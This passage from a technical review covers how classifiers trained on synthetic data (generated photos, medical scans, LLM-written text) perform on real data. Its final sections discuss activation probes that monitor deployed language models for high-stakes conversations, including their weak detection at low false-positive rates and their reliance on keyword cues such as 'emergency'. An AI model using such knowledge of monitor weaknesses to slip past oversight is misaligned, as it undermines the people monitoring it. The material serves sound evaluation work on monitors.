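The result is also consistent with information theory, since Stable Diffusion's pictures can't contain more information about LAION-2B than LAION-2B does. The generated pictures could still be more useful for training, for example by combining objects and scenes that never occur together in LAION-2B. Developers also can't use retrieval if they don't have access to the generator's training data, which many companies keep private.

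### Captions from real photographs

Prompts that contain only a class name produce narrow sets of pictures, so an obvious remedy is to ask for more variety. Adamkiewicz and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano describe the objects, foreground and background of each of the 100,000 real training photographs in two or three sentences. They then used each description, preceded by the class name, as a prompt.

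The captions raised accuracy on real photographs and increased coverage, most of all for the generators that had done badly with class names. With captions, the newer generators' ability to follow a prompt became an advantage. Captions also improved the depth-map classifiers, but barely helped those that relied on small patches or high frequencies, which capture fine texture that a caption can't fully specify.

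Captions also had to be varied. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues used only 100 captions per class and generated five pictures from each, the generators that had benefited most from captions lost some of the benefit. This method needs a real photograph for every caption. They present it as a best case, since a developer with those photographs could train on them instead.

### Choosing pictures by their covariance

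A developer with a few real photographs can also generate more pictures than needed and keep the most useful ones. In *High-dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection*, Rezaei, Kovacevic and colleagues (2025) worked out which synthetic examples to keep when training a linear regression, assuming pure covariate shift. They found that the error depends on the covariance of the synthetic inputs, meaning how much each feature varies and which features vary together.

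Suppose that there are two independent features, each with an average of zero, and that both have a variance of 1 in real data. A developer has 200 real examples and adds 800 synthetic ones, in which the variances are a and b. With noise of variance σ², the extra squared error of the fitted model is approximately

σ² × [1/(200 + 800a) + 1/(200 + 800b)]

With the real examples alone, the error is 0.010σ². If the synthetic variances match the real ones (a = b = 1), it falls to 0.0020σ². If the synthetic data has the same total variance but almost all of it is in one feature (a = 1.9 and b = 0.1), the error is 0.0042σ², about twice as high, because the added examples provide little information about the feature that hardly varies.

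Rezaei and colleagues prove that, with hundreds of features and enough real examples, a difference between the averages of the real and synthetic data has no effect in the limit. Roughly, this is because the averages differ along only one direction among hundreds, and the model can already learn the real average from the real examples. The difference matters when the model trains only on synthetic data.

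They turned this into a method for pictures. For each class, it starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the generated picture that brings the set's covariance closest to that of the real photographs, measured on 32 combinations of CLIP features. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 200 real pictures per class, adding 800 of the 10,000 that three text-to-image models had generated for each class:

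| Added to the 200 real pictures per class | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4% |
| 800 generated pictures chosen at random | 51.3% |
| 800 chosen by the best rival method | 54.2% |
| 800 chosen by covariance matching | 54.5% |
| 800 more real pictures | 61.1% |

Covariance matching closed about a third of the accuracy gap between training on randomly chosen generated pictures and training on real ones. The other method, which keeps clusters of generated pictures that lie near real ones, did almost as well. Covariance matching had a clearer lead, 54.0% to 52.8%, when the pool came from generators that Rezaei and colleagues had deliberately made less varied. Covariance matching only selects pictures from the pool, so it can't supply textures that no generator draws correctly.

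### Adding generated pictures to real ones

Azizi and colleagues added their 1.2 million generated pictures to ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, which raised the accuracy of every network they tried by 0.3 to 1.8 points. But larger amounts of generated pictures lowered accuracy. A ResNet-50 scored 76.4% when trained on photographs alone and 78.1% with equal numbers of photographs and generated pictures, but only 73.7% when generated pictures made up nine-tenths of a 12-million-picture training set.

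*Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) examines when adding generated pictures to real ones helps. Each generator learned only from the classifier's own training pictures, so it couldn't pass on knowledge from an outside collection. Kua and Song compared generated pictures with ordinary augmentation, which adds distorted, shifted or mirrored copies of the real pictures. The table shows results for CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, with equal numbers of added and real pictures. The variational autoencoder produced blurry pictures, and the diffusion model produced much sharper ones.

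| Classifier | Real only | With autoencoder pictures | With diffusion pictures | With ordinary augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.7% | 72.6% | 75.9% | 76.9% |
| Vision transformer | 58.7% | 59.0% | 63.1% | 61.3% |
| Swin-T | 58.7% | 58.6% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 41.9% | 42.5% | 51.4% | 46.6% |

The diffusion pictures helped the three weaker classifiers more than ordinary augmentation did, but lowered the accuracy of the strongest one. Their effect also depended on the amount of real data. On CIFAR-10, adding diffusion pictures raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 84.2% to 86.3% when it was trained on a fifth of the real pictures, but lowered it from 94.9% to 94.4% when it was trained on all of them. Ordinary augmentation raised accuracy in both cases, to 87.3% and 95.1%.

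Kua and Song explain this pattern with a bound on the classifier's excess error. Let n be the number of real pictures, α the number of generated pictures per real one, and d the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the real and generated distributions give to any set of labelled pictures. Up to constant factors, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the bound contains the terms

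[2α/(1 + α)] × d + √(log(1/δ)/((1 + α)n))

along with others for the stability of training and the error on the training set. Adding pictures increases the cost of the mismatch, d, but also makes the training set larger. The second effect is strongest when n is small. The possible gain also can't exceed the excess error of the classifier trained on real pictures alone, so a classifier that is already close to its best has little to gain.

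The bound doesn't predict how large the effect will be. CIFAR-100 has 45,000 training pictures after some are set aside for validation. With α = 1 and δ = 0.05, doubling the training set reduces the second term by only 0.0024. Kua and Song estimate that d was at least 0.08 for the diffusion model in the table, so the sum of the two terms increases, even though ConvNeXt-V2 gained 9.5 points.

Longer training explains part of the gain from adding generated pictures. Kua and Song fixed the number of passes through the data, so a classifier with more pictures also trained for more steps. With eight generated pictures for each real one, ConvNeXt-V2 reached 66.4%, but it took nine times as many steps as training on the real pictures alone. Where generated pictures helped most, ordinary augmentation with the same number of steps achieved most of the gain. Studies that compare generated pictures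 only with training on real pictures, without augmentation or extra steps, can therefore greatly overstate the value of generated pictures.

Even the most favourable recent result depends on the choice of baseline. In *Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) replaced text prompts with DINOv2's numerical descriptions of real training pictures and generated several variations on each picture. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, training only on synthetic pictures, with four times as many as in the real set, gave 79.3% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for training on the real pictures. But training on the real pictures with Mixup, an ordinary augmentation method that blends pairs of pictures and their labels, gave 81.6%.

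When Karthikeyan and colleagues added twice as many generated pictures to the real ones, accuracy rose to 82.2%, 0.6 points higher than with Mixup. With the 5,000 photographs in this subset's standard test set, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

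## Medical images: generated scans and scans from another hospital

Patient scans are scarce, private and slow for specialists to label, so medical researchers have strong reasons to train on generated images. Shift also occurs without generated images, because scans from two hospitals can differ enough to lower a classifier's accuracy.

### What 160 studies found

In *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (JMIR AI, 2026), Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta and colleagues reviewed 160 studies. Their search of four databases for peer-reviewed papers published between January 2020 and September 2025 returned 7,302 records. They included studies that generated new images of human patients, rather than converting one kind of scan into another, and measured how well a diagnostic algorithm performed after training on those images. They excluded studies of microscope images.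 About three-quarters of the included studies used generative adversarial networks, and 17.5% used diffusion models.

Segmentation studies usually report the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their sizes. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels and a network marks 80 pixels, 60 of them inside the tumour. The Dice score is 2 × 60/(100 + 80) = 67%. Intersection over union, the usual score for street scenes, is 60/120 = 50%.

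With synthetic-only training, the median change in the Dice score was −10.2% compared with training on real images. This is a relative change, so a score of 0.85 would fall to about 0.76. AUROC also tended to fall, while accuracy fell less. Adding synthetic images to real ones had the opposite effect:

| Score | What it measures | Median relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of positive predictions that are correct | +7.8% |
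| Recall | Share of actual positives found | +5.3% |
| Accuracy | Share of all predictions that are correct | +4.3% |
| AUROC | Ranking of positives above negatives | +4.0% |
| Specificity | Share of actual negatives labelled negative | +1.5% |
| Dice | Overlap of predicted and true regions | +1.2% |

These medians are rough summaries, not estimates of what a developer should expect. Each comparison counts equally regardless of sample size, and a study that tested several models or tasks could contribute several comparisons. More than 80% of the studies did not fully report sample sizes and variation, so Folguera-Profitós and colleagues could not do a proper meta-analysis. They also counted conventionally augmented training sets separately, so the +4.3% is not a gain over ordinary augmentation, which often achieves much of the same benefit for photographs.

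Only 60 of the 160 studies had a low risk of bias, while 67 raised some concerns and 33 raised serious ones. These counts are uncertain because the two assessors agreed on only 55% of their ratings before discussing them. The medians include studies from all three groups. One recurring concern was whether the researchers had kept the generator's training data separate from the test data. If a generator learns from test patients, its images can pass information about them to the classifier. That would understate the harm of synthetic-only training and overstate the benefit of adding synthetic images. The direction of the two results is therefore more reliable than their size.

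Training only on synthetic images sometimes works. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples* (2025), researchers replaced real microscope images with generated ones in steps of 10% until no real training images remained. Accuracy and AUROC stayed stable on real test patients, both for telling leukaemia patients from donors and for telling one type of leukaemia from others.

### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

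The loss between real hospitals provides a baseline for these results. An early and influential measurement came from Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They then tested the networks on new patients from these hospitals and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The table shows AUROC:

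| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

Training a classifier on NIH scans instead of Mount Sinai scans lowered its AUROC on Mount Sinai's patients by 0.107. The reverse substitution lowered AUROC on NIH's patients by only 0.033. The Indiana results are imprecise because that test set contained just 39 cases of pneumonia.

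The network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 when Zech and colleagues pooled the two test sets, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the separate sets. The pooled score was higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

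The networks could easily have learned to do this. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error, since the two used scanners from different manufacturers.

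### Shortcut learning

Relying on a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in deployment is called shortcut learning. In a medical classifier, it can happen as follows:

1. A feature unrelated to the illness becomes associated with it in the training data. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 X-rays carry the mark of a hospital ward's scanner, and 400 of those patients have pneumonia. Of the 500 patients without the mark, 100 have pneumonia.
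2. Training favours whatever reduces the loss. The rule "mark means pneumonia" is right for 80% of the patients. If a rule based on the lungs is right for only 75%, the mark is the better cue.
3. Test X-rays from the same hospital have the same association, so the rule passes the test.
4. At another hospital, the scanners put this mark on every X-ray. The rule now labels every patient as ill. If half of them are ill, its accuracy is 50%, while the rule based on the lungs is still right for 75%.

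Zech and colleagues tested this explanation by selecting 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals and varying only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. The overall pneumonia rate stayed at 5%. In the table below, the second column is calculated from the chosen rates, and the last two show the networks' measured AUROC.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC from hospital alone | Same two hospitals | Indiana |
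|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the networks improved on patients from the same two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana. Indiana had too few cases to be sure that performance there declined, but the growing difference between the last two columns is strong evidence that the networks used a shortcut.

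*Evaluation of deep learning for COVID‐19 diagnosis* (2021) gives a more extreme example. Researchers trained a network to separate COVID-19 X-rays in one collection from normal X-rays in another, then took the normal test X-rays from a third collection. The network still recognised 96% of the COVID-19 cases, but its specificity was zero, so it labelled essentially every normal X-ray as COVID-19. It had probably learned to recognise the first collection of normal X-rays and to treat anything else as COVID-19.

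### Whether a shortcut is covariate shift

A classifier can improve its predictions on the source data by using a hospital mark. Suppose a certain shadow on the lung is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. A patient with this shadow has a 68% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate, and about a 5% chance at NIH's. If the image also reveals the hospital, scans from the two hospitals are different inputs with different correct probabilities, so even the best possible classifier would use the mark.

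Moving that classifier to a hospital whose images look different can still be pure covariate shift, where the inputs fall outside the training data's coverage. If the other hospital used Mount Sinai's scanners on mostly healthy outpatients, it would be concept shift, because the same shadow with the same mark would indicate pneumonia much less often.

The hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study had different pneumonia rates and labelling rules, so the shift between them was not pure covariate shift. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays counted a case as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two hospitals used. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore have come from the labels, and more varied images would not have recovered it.

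### Tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital

Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, comes closer to covariate shift. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for natural distribution shifts, turned 50 of these slides into about 450,000 small pictures. A classifier decides whether each picture contains tumour tissue. Half of the pictures in every split contain it, so the class frequencies don't change. Pathologists outlined the tumours at all five hospitals. The main difference between hospitals is how laboratories stain the tissue to make it visible.

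Classifiers trained on images from three hospitals were 93.2% accurate on new images from those hospitals, 84.9% accurate at a fourth hospital and 70.3% accurate at a fifth. The fifth hospital was chosen for the benchmark's final test because its images looked the most distinctive, so the 22.9-point drop there is not typical.

The researchers recovered most of this loss by moving one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, which raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. More elaborate training methods did not help. For example, CORAL, which makes the averages and covariances of a network's features similar across the training hospitals, reduced accuracy at the fifth hospital to 59.5%.

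Scores at the familiar hospitals were also little help in choosing a classifier. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with 95% accuracy at those hospitals had accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

The benchmark and the pneumonia study are now old, but later tests have found similar problems. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions* (2024), Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the set it had been developed with and 0.67 on the other, even though both sets came from the same institution. The second set covered a period ending almost a year later.

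In *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* (2025), researchers trained a classifier on 181 real bone scans from one centre to detect signs of cancer that had spread to the bones. Its AUROC was 0.436 in internal testing and between 0.487 and 0.626 on four external groups of patients. They report that adding generated scans improved generalisation, but the classifier had a lot of room to improve because its initial performance was close to chance.

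Adding synthetic images to the training data doesn't guarantee better results on outside data. In *Synthetic versus real*, Moreno-Tagle, Olveres and Escalante-Ramírez (2024) report 87% accuracy in external validation for their best classifier trained on real and synthetic images, and 93% for one trained only on real images. The two classifiers used different network designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the synthetic images. In their 2026 review, Folguera-Profitós and colleagues call for rigorous external validation before clinics use such methods.

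### Melanomas that dermatologists accept as real

Realistic pictures can still be poor training data. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026) showed two dermatologists 100 real and 100 generated pictures of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The dermatologists, both co-authors, correctly labelled 71% and 62% of the pictures as real or generated. One mistook 9% of the generated pictures for real ones and the other 46%, so how convincing the pictures were depended heavily on the viewer.

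A classifier trained on real pictures recognised 98.8% of the real melanomas but only 83.3% of the generated ones. It therefore classified about one in six of the generated pictures labelled "melanoma" as something else. The difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because the real pictures came from a public dataset that the classifier could have trained on.

Lin and colleagues then added 6,500 generated melanomas to a real training set in which only about 2% of the pictures were melanomas. AUROC on real test pictures rose from 0.925 to 0.945. The test set had only 40 melanomas, so each score has a standard error of roughly 0.03, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

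Their other scores point to a possible problem. Accuracy rose from 85.07% to 98.27%, but labelling every picture benign would already give 98%. They also report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × melanomas found/(2 × melanomas found + all errors)

On 2,000 test pictures, the classifier trained only on real pictures made about 299 errors. Its F1 score of 0.168 implies that it found about 30 of the 40 melanomas. After training with the generated pictures, the classifier made about 35 errors and had an F1 score of 0.259, which implies that it found only about 6 melanomas. A lower threshold could recover many of the missed cases, since the classifier's ranking of the pictures did not get worse, but the classifier would be dangerous at the threshold used for these scores.

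Shortcut learning could explain this result. Every generated picture in the training set showed a melanoma, and more than nine in ten of the melanoma pictures were generated. Any trace left by the generator therefore always indicated melanoma in training, but pictures of real melanomas don't have it. Generating benign pictures with the same model would make such traces less predictive of melanoma.

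Dermatologists who judge pictures one at a time also cannot tell whether the whole set is repetitive, as the sets from many of the text-to-image generators were. *The Beauty or the Beast* (2023) notes that the standard training objective for generative adversarial networks rewards realism but not variety, so these networks are prone to producing only a few kinds of picture.

Automatic measures of similarity, by contrast, can miss flaws that would make a doctor reject a picture at once. One of Lin and colleagues' generators had the best score on a common measure that compares the average features of real and generated pictures and how those features vary together. Yet about 60% of a sample of its pictures had visible grid patterns, which a classifier could learn as a sign of cancer. *And Artificial Intelligence Created the Polyps…* (2026), a commentary on generated pictures of bowel growths,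 concludes that using such pictures to train AI would require much stricter validation than using them to teach doctors.

### Brain scans with random contrast

The most successful synthetic-only method for medical scans makes no attempt at realism. Billot, Greve and colleagues (2021), in *SynthSeg*, trained a network to outline the structures of the brain without showing it a single real scan. They applied domain randomisation, the approach described earlier for street scenes, to three-dimensional maps that record which structure each point in a real brain belongs to. For each training example, their program

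1. picks one of 1,020 maps and randomly rotates, stretches and bends it
2. gives each structure a random average brightness and a random amount of variation
3. adds uneven brightness across the scan, like that caused by a real scanner
4. blurs the result to imitate a random slice thickness and spacing
5. trains the network to recover the map from the resulting picture.

The labels are correct because the program draws the picture from the map. The anatomy is still real, so the method randomises appearance much more than content.

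Billot and colleagues compared this network with one trained on real T1 scans, a common type of MRI, and with two methods that adapt a network to unlabelled scans of the target type. The table shows Dice scores:

| Test scans | Trained on real T1 scans | Better adaptation method | SynthSeg |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1, from a training collection | 0.91 | – | 0.88 |
| T1, from another collection | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
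| Proton density, another type of MRI | – | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| CT, which uses X-rays | – | 0.62 | 0.76 |

SynthSeg scored 0.03 lower than the other network on scans like those that network had trained on, but higher on all the others. Unlike the adaptation methods, it did not need retraining for each type of scan.

Random brightness removes a shortcut, as random textures do for street scenes. Fluid in the brain is dark in T1 scans and bright in T2 scans, another common type. A network trained only on T1 scans can learn that dark regions in the middle of the brain are fluid, which is wrong for T2. In SynthSeg's training data, fluid can have any brightness, so the network has to use cues that change little between scan types.

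Making the training images more realistic lowered the scores. Billot and colleagues trained separate versions of the model on images that imitated the resolution of each kind of target scan, and these scored 1.4 Dice points lower on average (one point is 0.01). Versions trained on images that imitated both resolution and contrast scored 2.6 points lower. Slightly narrowing the range of random brightness had almost no effect, but narrowing it further lowered the score by 2.1 points, possibly because some real scans then fell outside the range. The benefit of unrealistic images therefore seems to come from covering all the contrasts real scans might have, rather than from being unrealistic.

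Varied anatomy also helped. Turning off the random deformations lowered the score by 4.3 points. With only 20 hand-labelled maps, the network did worse on people whose brains had changed greatly with age or disease. Adding 1,000 automatically labelled maps from more varied people raised the average score by 4.7 points for the 30 people with the largest fluid-filled spaces in one test set.

This approach works because a brain structure keeps its label whatever its brightness. Randomising the colours of skin pictures in the same way could remove evidence for the label, since dermatologists use uneven colour as a sign of melanoma.

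## Classifiers trained on text written by language models

A text's label depends on its wording, so developers can't randomise the wording the way SynthSeg randomises the brightness of a brain scan. They usually have a language model write examples of each class. On real texts, classifiers trained on these examples lose anywhere from a few points of accuracy to nearly all the accuracy they could have gained from training.

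### Ten tasks in 2023

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write 3,000 texts per class for ten tasks, once with instructions alone and once with a few real texts in each prompt. They trained some classifiers on the generated texts and others on the same number of real texts, then tested them all on real texts. The scores are historical, since GPT-3.5-Turbo is long out of date. The table lists the tasks from least to most subjective and gives the macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) of classifiers built on the language model RoBERTa.

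| Task | Real texts | Generated from instructions | Generated with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 94.6 | 88.6 | 92.9 |
| Relation between two named things | 97.0 | 91.4 | 94.1 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 89.0 | 81.2 | 82.4 |
| Spam text messages | 97.3 | 93.5 | 94.0 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 91.3 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Irony in tweets | 74.0 | 57.8 | 83.3 |
| Emotion in tweets | 75.8 | 64.6 | 66.3 |
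| Sarcasm in headlines | 91.8 | 54.3 | 61.5 |
| Sentiment of financial news | 85.0 | 58.5 | 75.0 |
| Humour | 96.7 | 54.9 | 84.0 |

When the prompts contained only instructions, the loss was 4 to 8 points on the first four tasks and 11 to 42 points on the other six. Adding real examples to the prompts reduced the average loss from 17 points to about 7. Those examples came from a tenth of the real training set, which a developer starting without real data would not have.

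Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to subjectivity, which they measured by having 54 crowd workers compare the tasks in pairs and pick the more objective one. But their instructions defined an objective task partly as one where clear features such as keywords determine the label. The ranking therefore combines how much personal judgement a task needs with how easily a few words reveal the label. The second property could explain much of the pattern on its own, because a language model can probably reproduce the vocabulary of a sports report more easily than the cues that mark a joke.

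Detecting irony in tweets was the only task where classifiers trained on generated texts scored higher than those trained on real texts. Classifiers trained on real texts scored lower on this task than on any other, so the real texts may have had noisy labels, and the generated texts may have had cleaner ones.

### Asking for a sarcastic headline

The classifier trained on headlines generated from instructions alone recognised sarcasm with 54.3% accuracy, little better than guessing. One likely reason is that the generated headlines were too similar to one another. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* that prompts naming only the class may limit variety and pass on the model's systematic biases, so they add attributes such as length and style to the prompt.

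But the prompt can also change which label a headline should get. In the real dataset, the sarcastic headlines come from The Onion, a satirical site, and the others from HuffPost, an ordinary news site. The Onion's jokes are often deadpan, while a language model asked for sarcasm might write something openly mocking. Suppose that half of the headlines in each set are sarcastic, and that they divide as follows:

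| | Openly mocking | Deadpan and odd | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, sarcastic | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Real, serious | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Generated, sarcastic | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Generated, serious | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Openly mocking headlines make up 5% of the real set and 45% of the generated one, so the inputs have changed. The label probabilities have changed too. A deadpan headline has a 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82% chance of being sarcastic in the real set, but only a 0.1/(0.1 + 0.2) = 33% chance in the generated set. A classifier trained on the generated headlines therefore learns to call deadpan ones serious. It is right for 95% of generated headlines but only 55% of real ones, while the best rule for the real set is right for 90%. These numbers are invented for illustration, but a loss of this size can occur even when every generated headline is labeled correctly.

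The classifier's input determines whether the change in label probabilities counts as concept shift, as with the coughing patients whose age was not recorded. If the full wording of a headline is always enough to tell a deadpan joke from an odd but true story, the shift is pure covariate shift, and generating a wider range of headlines could correct it. If a reader would also need to know where the headline appeared, the same text has different label probabilities in the two sets, which is concept shift.

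A language model can also apply a label such as "sarcastic" differently from human annotators. Asking for both long and short headlines would then vary the inputs, but it would not bring the labels closer to the annotators'. Including real examples in the prompt can help with both problems, though not reliably. It raised the score by 29 points for humour but by only 7 for sarcasm.

### Eleven languages in 2026

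In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) used a newer generator, Llama-3 70B, and guided it with ten real examples for each class and language. The model wrote texts in 11 languages for classifying sentiment, topic and user intent, and in English for detecting sarcasm.

Pecher and colleagues then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a smaller multilingual model. With up to about 100 training texts, generated and human-labelled texts gave similar accuracy. With 400, accuracy was higher with human-labelled texts, by up to 5 points in English and German and by up to 10 points in languages with fewer resources, such as Welsh and Swahili. Accuracy kept rising as they added human-labelled texts but levelled off as they added generated ones, which they attributed to a lack of variety in the generated texts. They had made no special effort to generate varied texts.

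In one comparison, the source of the examples made a difference of at most about 2%. Two small language models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, received the examples in their prompts, and two examples per class usually worked best. With so few examples, their source had little chance to matter, so the result is weak evidence about training a classifier on hundreds of texts.

The gap for sarcasm also looks small, at up to 4 F1 points, compared with 30 in the 2023 experiment that put real examples in the prompts. The newer generator may explain part of the difference. But the training sets contained at most 200 texts, and adding more real ones hardly raised the score. The gap was therefore bound to be small, because the classifiers learned little even from real data.

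### Activation probes for high-stakes conversations

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, its activations, which change from layer to layer. An activation probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations at one layer rather than from the text itself. Developers use probes to monitor deployed models because the model has already computed the activations, so a probe adds little computation. A probe on Llama-3.3-70B needs about 16,000 operations per token, whereas running that model again as a judge takes about 140 billion. Real conversations that a monitor should catch are often scarce, so developers usually train probes on synthetic ones.

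McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training texts in four languages, varying the tone, length and style. Their main probe learns two lists of numbers, q and v. If a_j stands for the activations of token j, the probe's score for a text is

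Σ α_j (v·a_j), where α_j = exp(q·a_j)/Σ exp(q·a_i)

The list v gives each token a score, and q decides how much weight that score gets.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic texts and averaged about 0.916 on six outside datasets, including medical records, chatbot conversations and social media posts. One of the six, ToolACE, is a synthetic set of conversations with tool-using assistants, so the comparison is not purely between synthetic and real text.

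GPT-4o labelled the test conversations with the same instructions that McKenzie and colleagues had used to filter the training texts. This kept the labelling rule roughly constant, so the shift is closer to pure covariate shift than in the sarcasm experiments. However, the scores measure agreement with GPT-4o. The researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with its labels 87% of the time. They had removed conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, which a deployed probe would also have to handle.

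The synthetic texts averaged 99 tokens, while the averages for the outside datasets ranged from 23 to 804. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between word frequencies was 0.02 for new synthetic texts and between 0.82 and 2.50 for the outside datasets. But divergence was a poor predictor of the drop in performance. AUROC was 0.90 on a set of harmful prompts with a divergence of 0.82, and 0.95 on a set of chatbot conversations with a divergence of 1.77.

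False cues caused some of the errors. On the training data, a classifier that only counted words was 88.9% accurate. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" pointed to high stakes, and words such as "minor" and "delightful" to low stakes. The probe flagged a harmless question about carrying a food order through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". Other errors came from missing context. Looking up a share price is usually routine, but it can be high-stakes if a financial company relies on the answer for live trading. More varied training texts can't solve that problem if the conversation doesn't reveal the company's situation.

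### A high AUROC with a weak detection rate

The best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes conversations at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of low-stakes ones. The best language model used as a judge detected 55%.

These figures are compatible with a high AUROC because AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%. The range below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that average. A probe that detected nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUROC of 0.99.

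A simple model gives a sense of the usual relation. Suppose that the scores of low-stakes and high-stakes conversations follow two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, whose averages are d apart. Then

- AUROC = Φ(d/√2)
- detection rate at 1% false positives = Φ(d − 2.33)

An AUROC of 0.916 implies d = 1.95 and a detection rate of 35%, not far from the measured 43%. An AUROC of 0.99 implies d = 3.29 and a detection rate of 83%, so a loss of 0.074 in AUROC can cut the detection rate by more than half.

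Even a 1% false positive rate can produce many false alarms. If one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, then among 100,000 conversations the probe catches 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and wrongly flags 999 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter, with a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, and sending uncertain cases to a more expensive model. In the bell-curve model, a 20% false positive rate raises the detection rate to 87%.

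The probes also tended to underestimate the stakes of the outside conversations, so a threshold chosen on synthetic texts could miss more cases than expected.

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the deployment setting, half of them high-stakes, improved the probes' average AUROC on the four datasets that had examples to spare for training. With more, the probes outperformed the best language-model judge. Even with 256 deployment examples, probes trained on both synthetic texts and deployment examples did better than those trained on the deployment examples alone. Training on synthetic texts first and deployment examples afterwards worked slightly better than mixing them.

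### How many synthetic conversations a probe needs

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) measured how quickly probes improve with more synthetic training data. The probes monitored whether a situation is high-stakes, whether an assistant's reply is harmful to a person, and whether the reply follows the user's instruction. They read the activations of Gemma-3-27B, and four other language models wrote the training conversations. The tests used fourteen datasets, four each for the first two concepts and six for the third.

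The table shows AUROC, averaged over the four generators and the datasets for each concept. The prompts for these conversations described the kinds of conversation in the tests.

| Synthetic conversations | High-stakes | Harmful reply | Instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.804 | 0.639 | 0.587 |
| 30 | 0.884 | 0.838 | 0.636 |
| 80 | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.706 |
| 170 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 0.749 |
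| 590 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.841 |

To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with the formula

AUROC = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where n is the number of training conversations, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k controls how steeply it rises. At n = m the probe has made exactly half of its total gain, so m is the half-gain size. Suppose that L is 0.5, U is 0.9 and k is 1. With m = 20, the AUROC is 0.70 after 20 conversations and 0.82 after 80. With m = 160, reaching the same two scores takes 160 and 640 conversations.

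The median half-gain size was 22 for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction following. Individual estimates are rough, and for a third of the curves the 95% confidence interval for m spans more than a factor of ten. But the concept and the test dataset together accounted for 42% to 45% of the variation in the logarithm of half-gain size, while the generator, the monitored model and the amount of detail in the prompt accounted for less than 10%.

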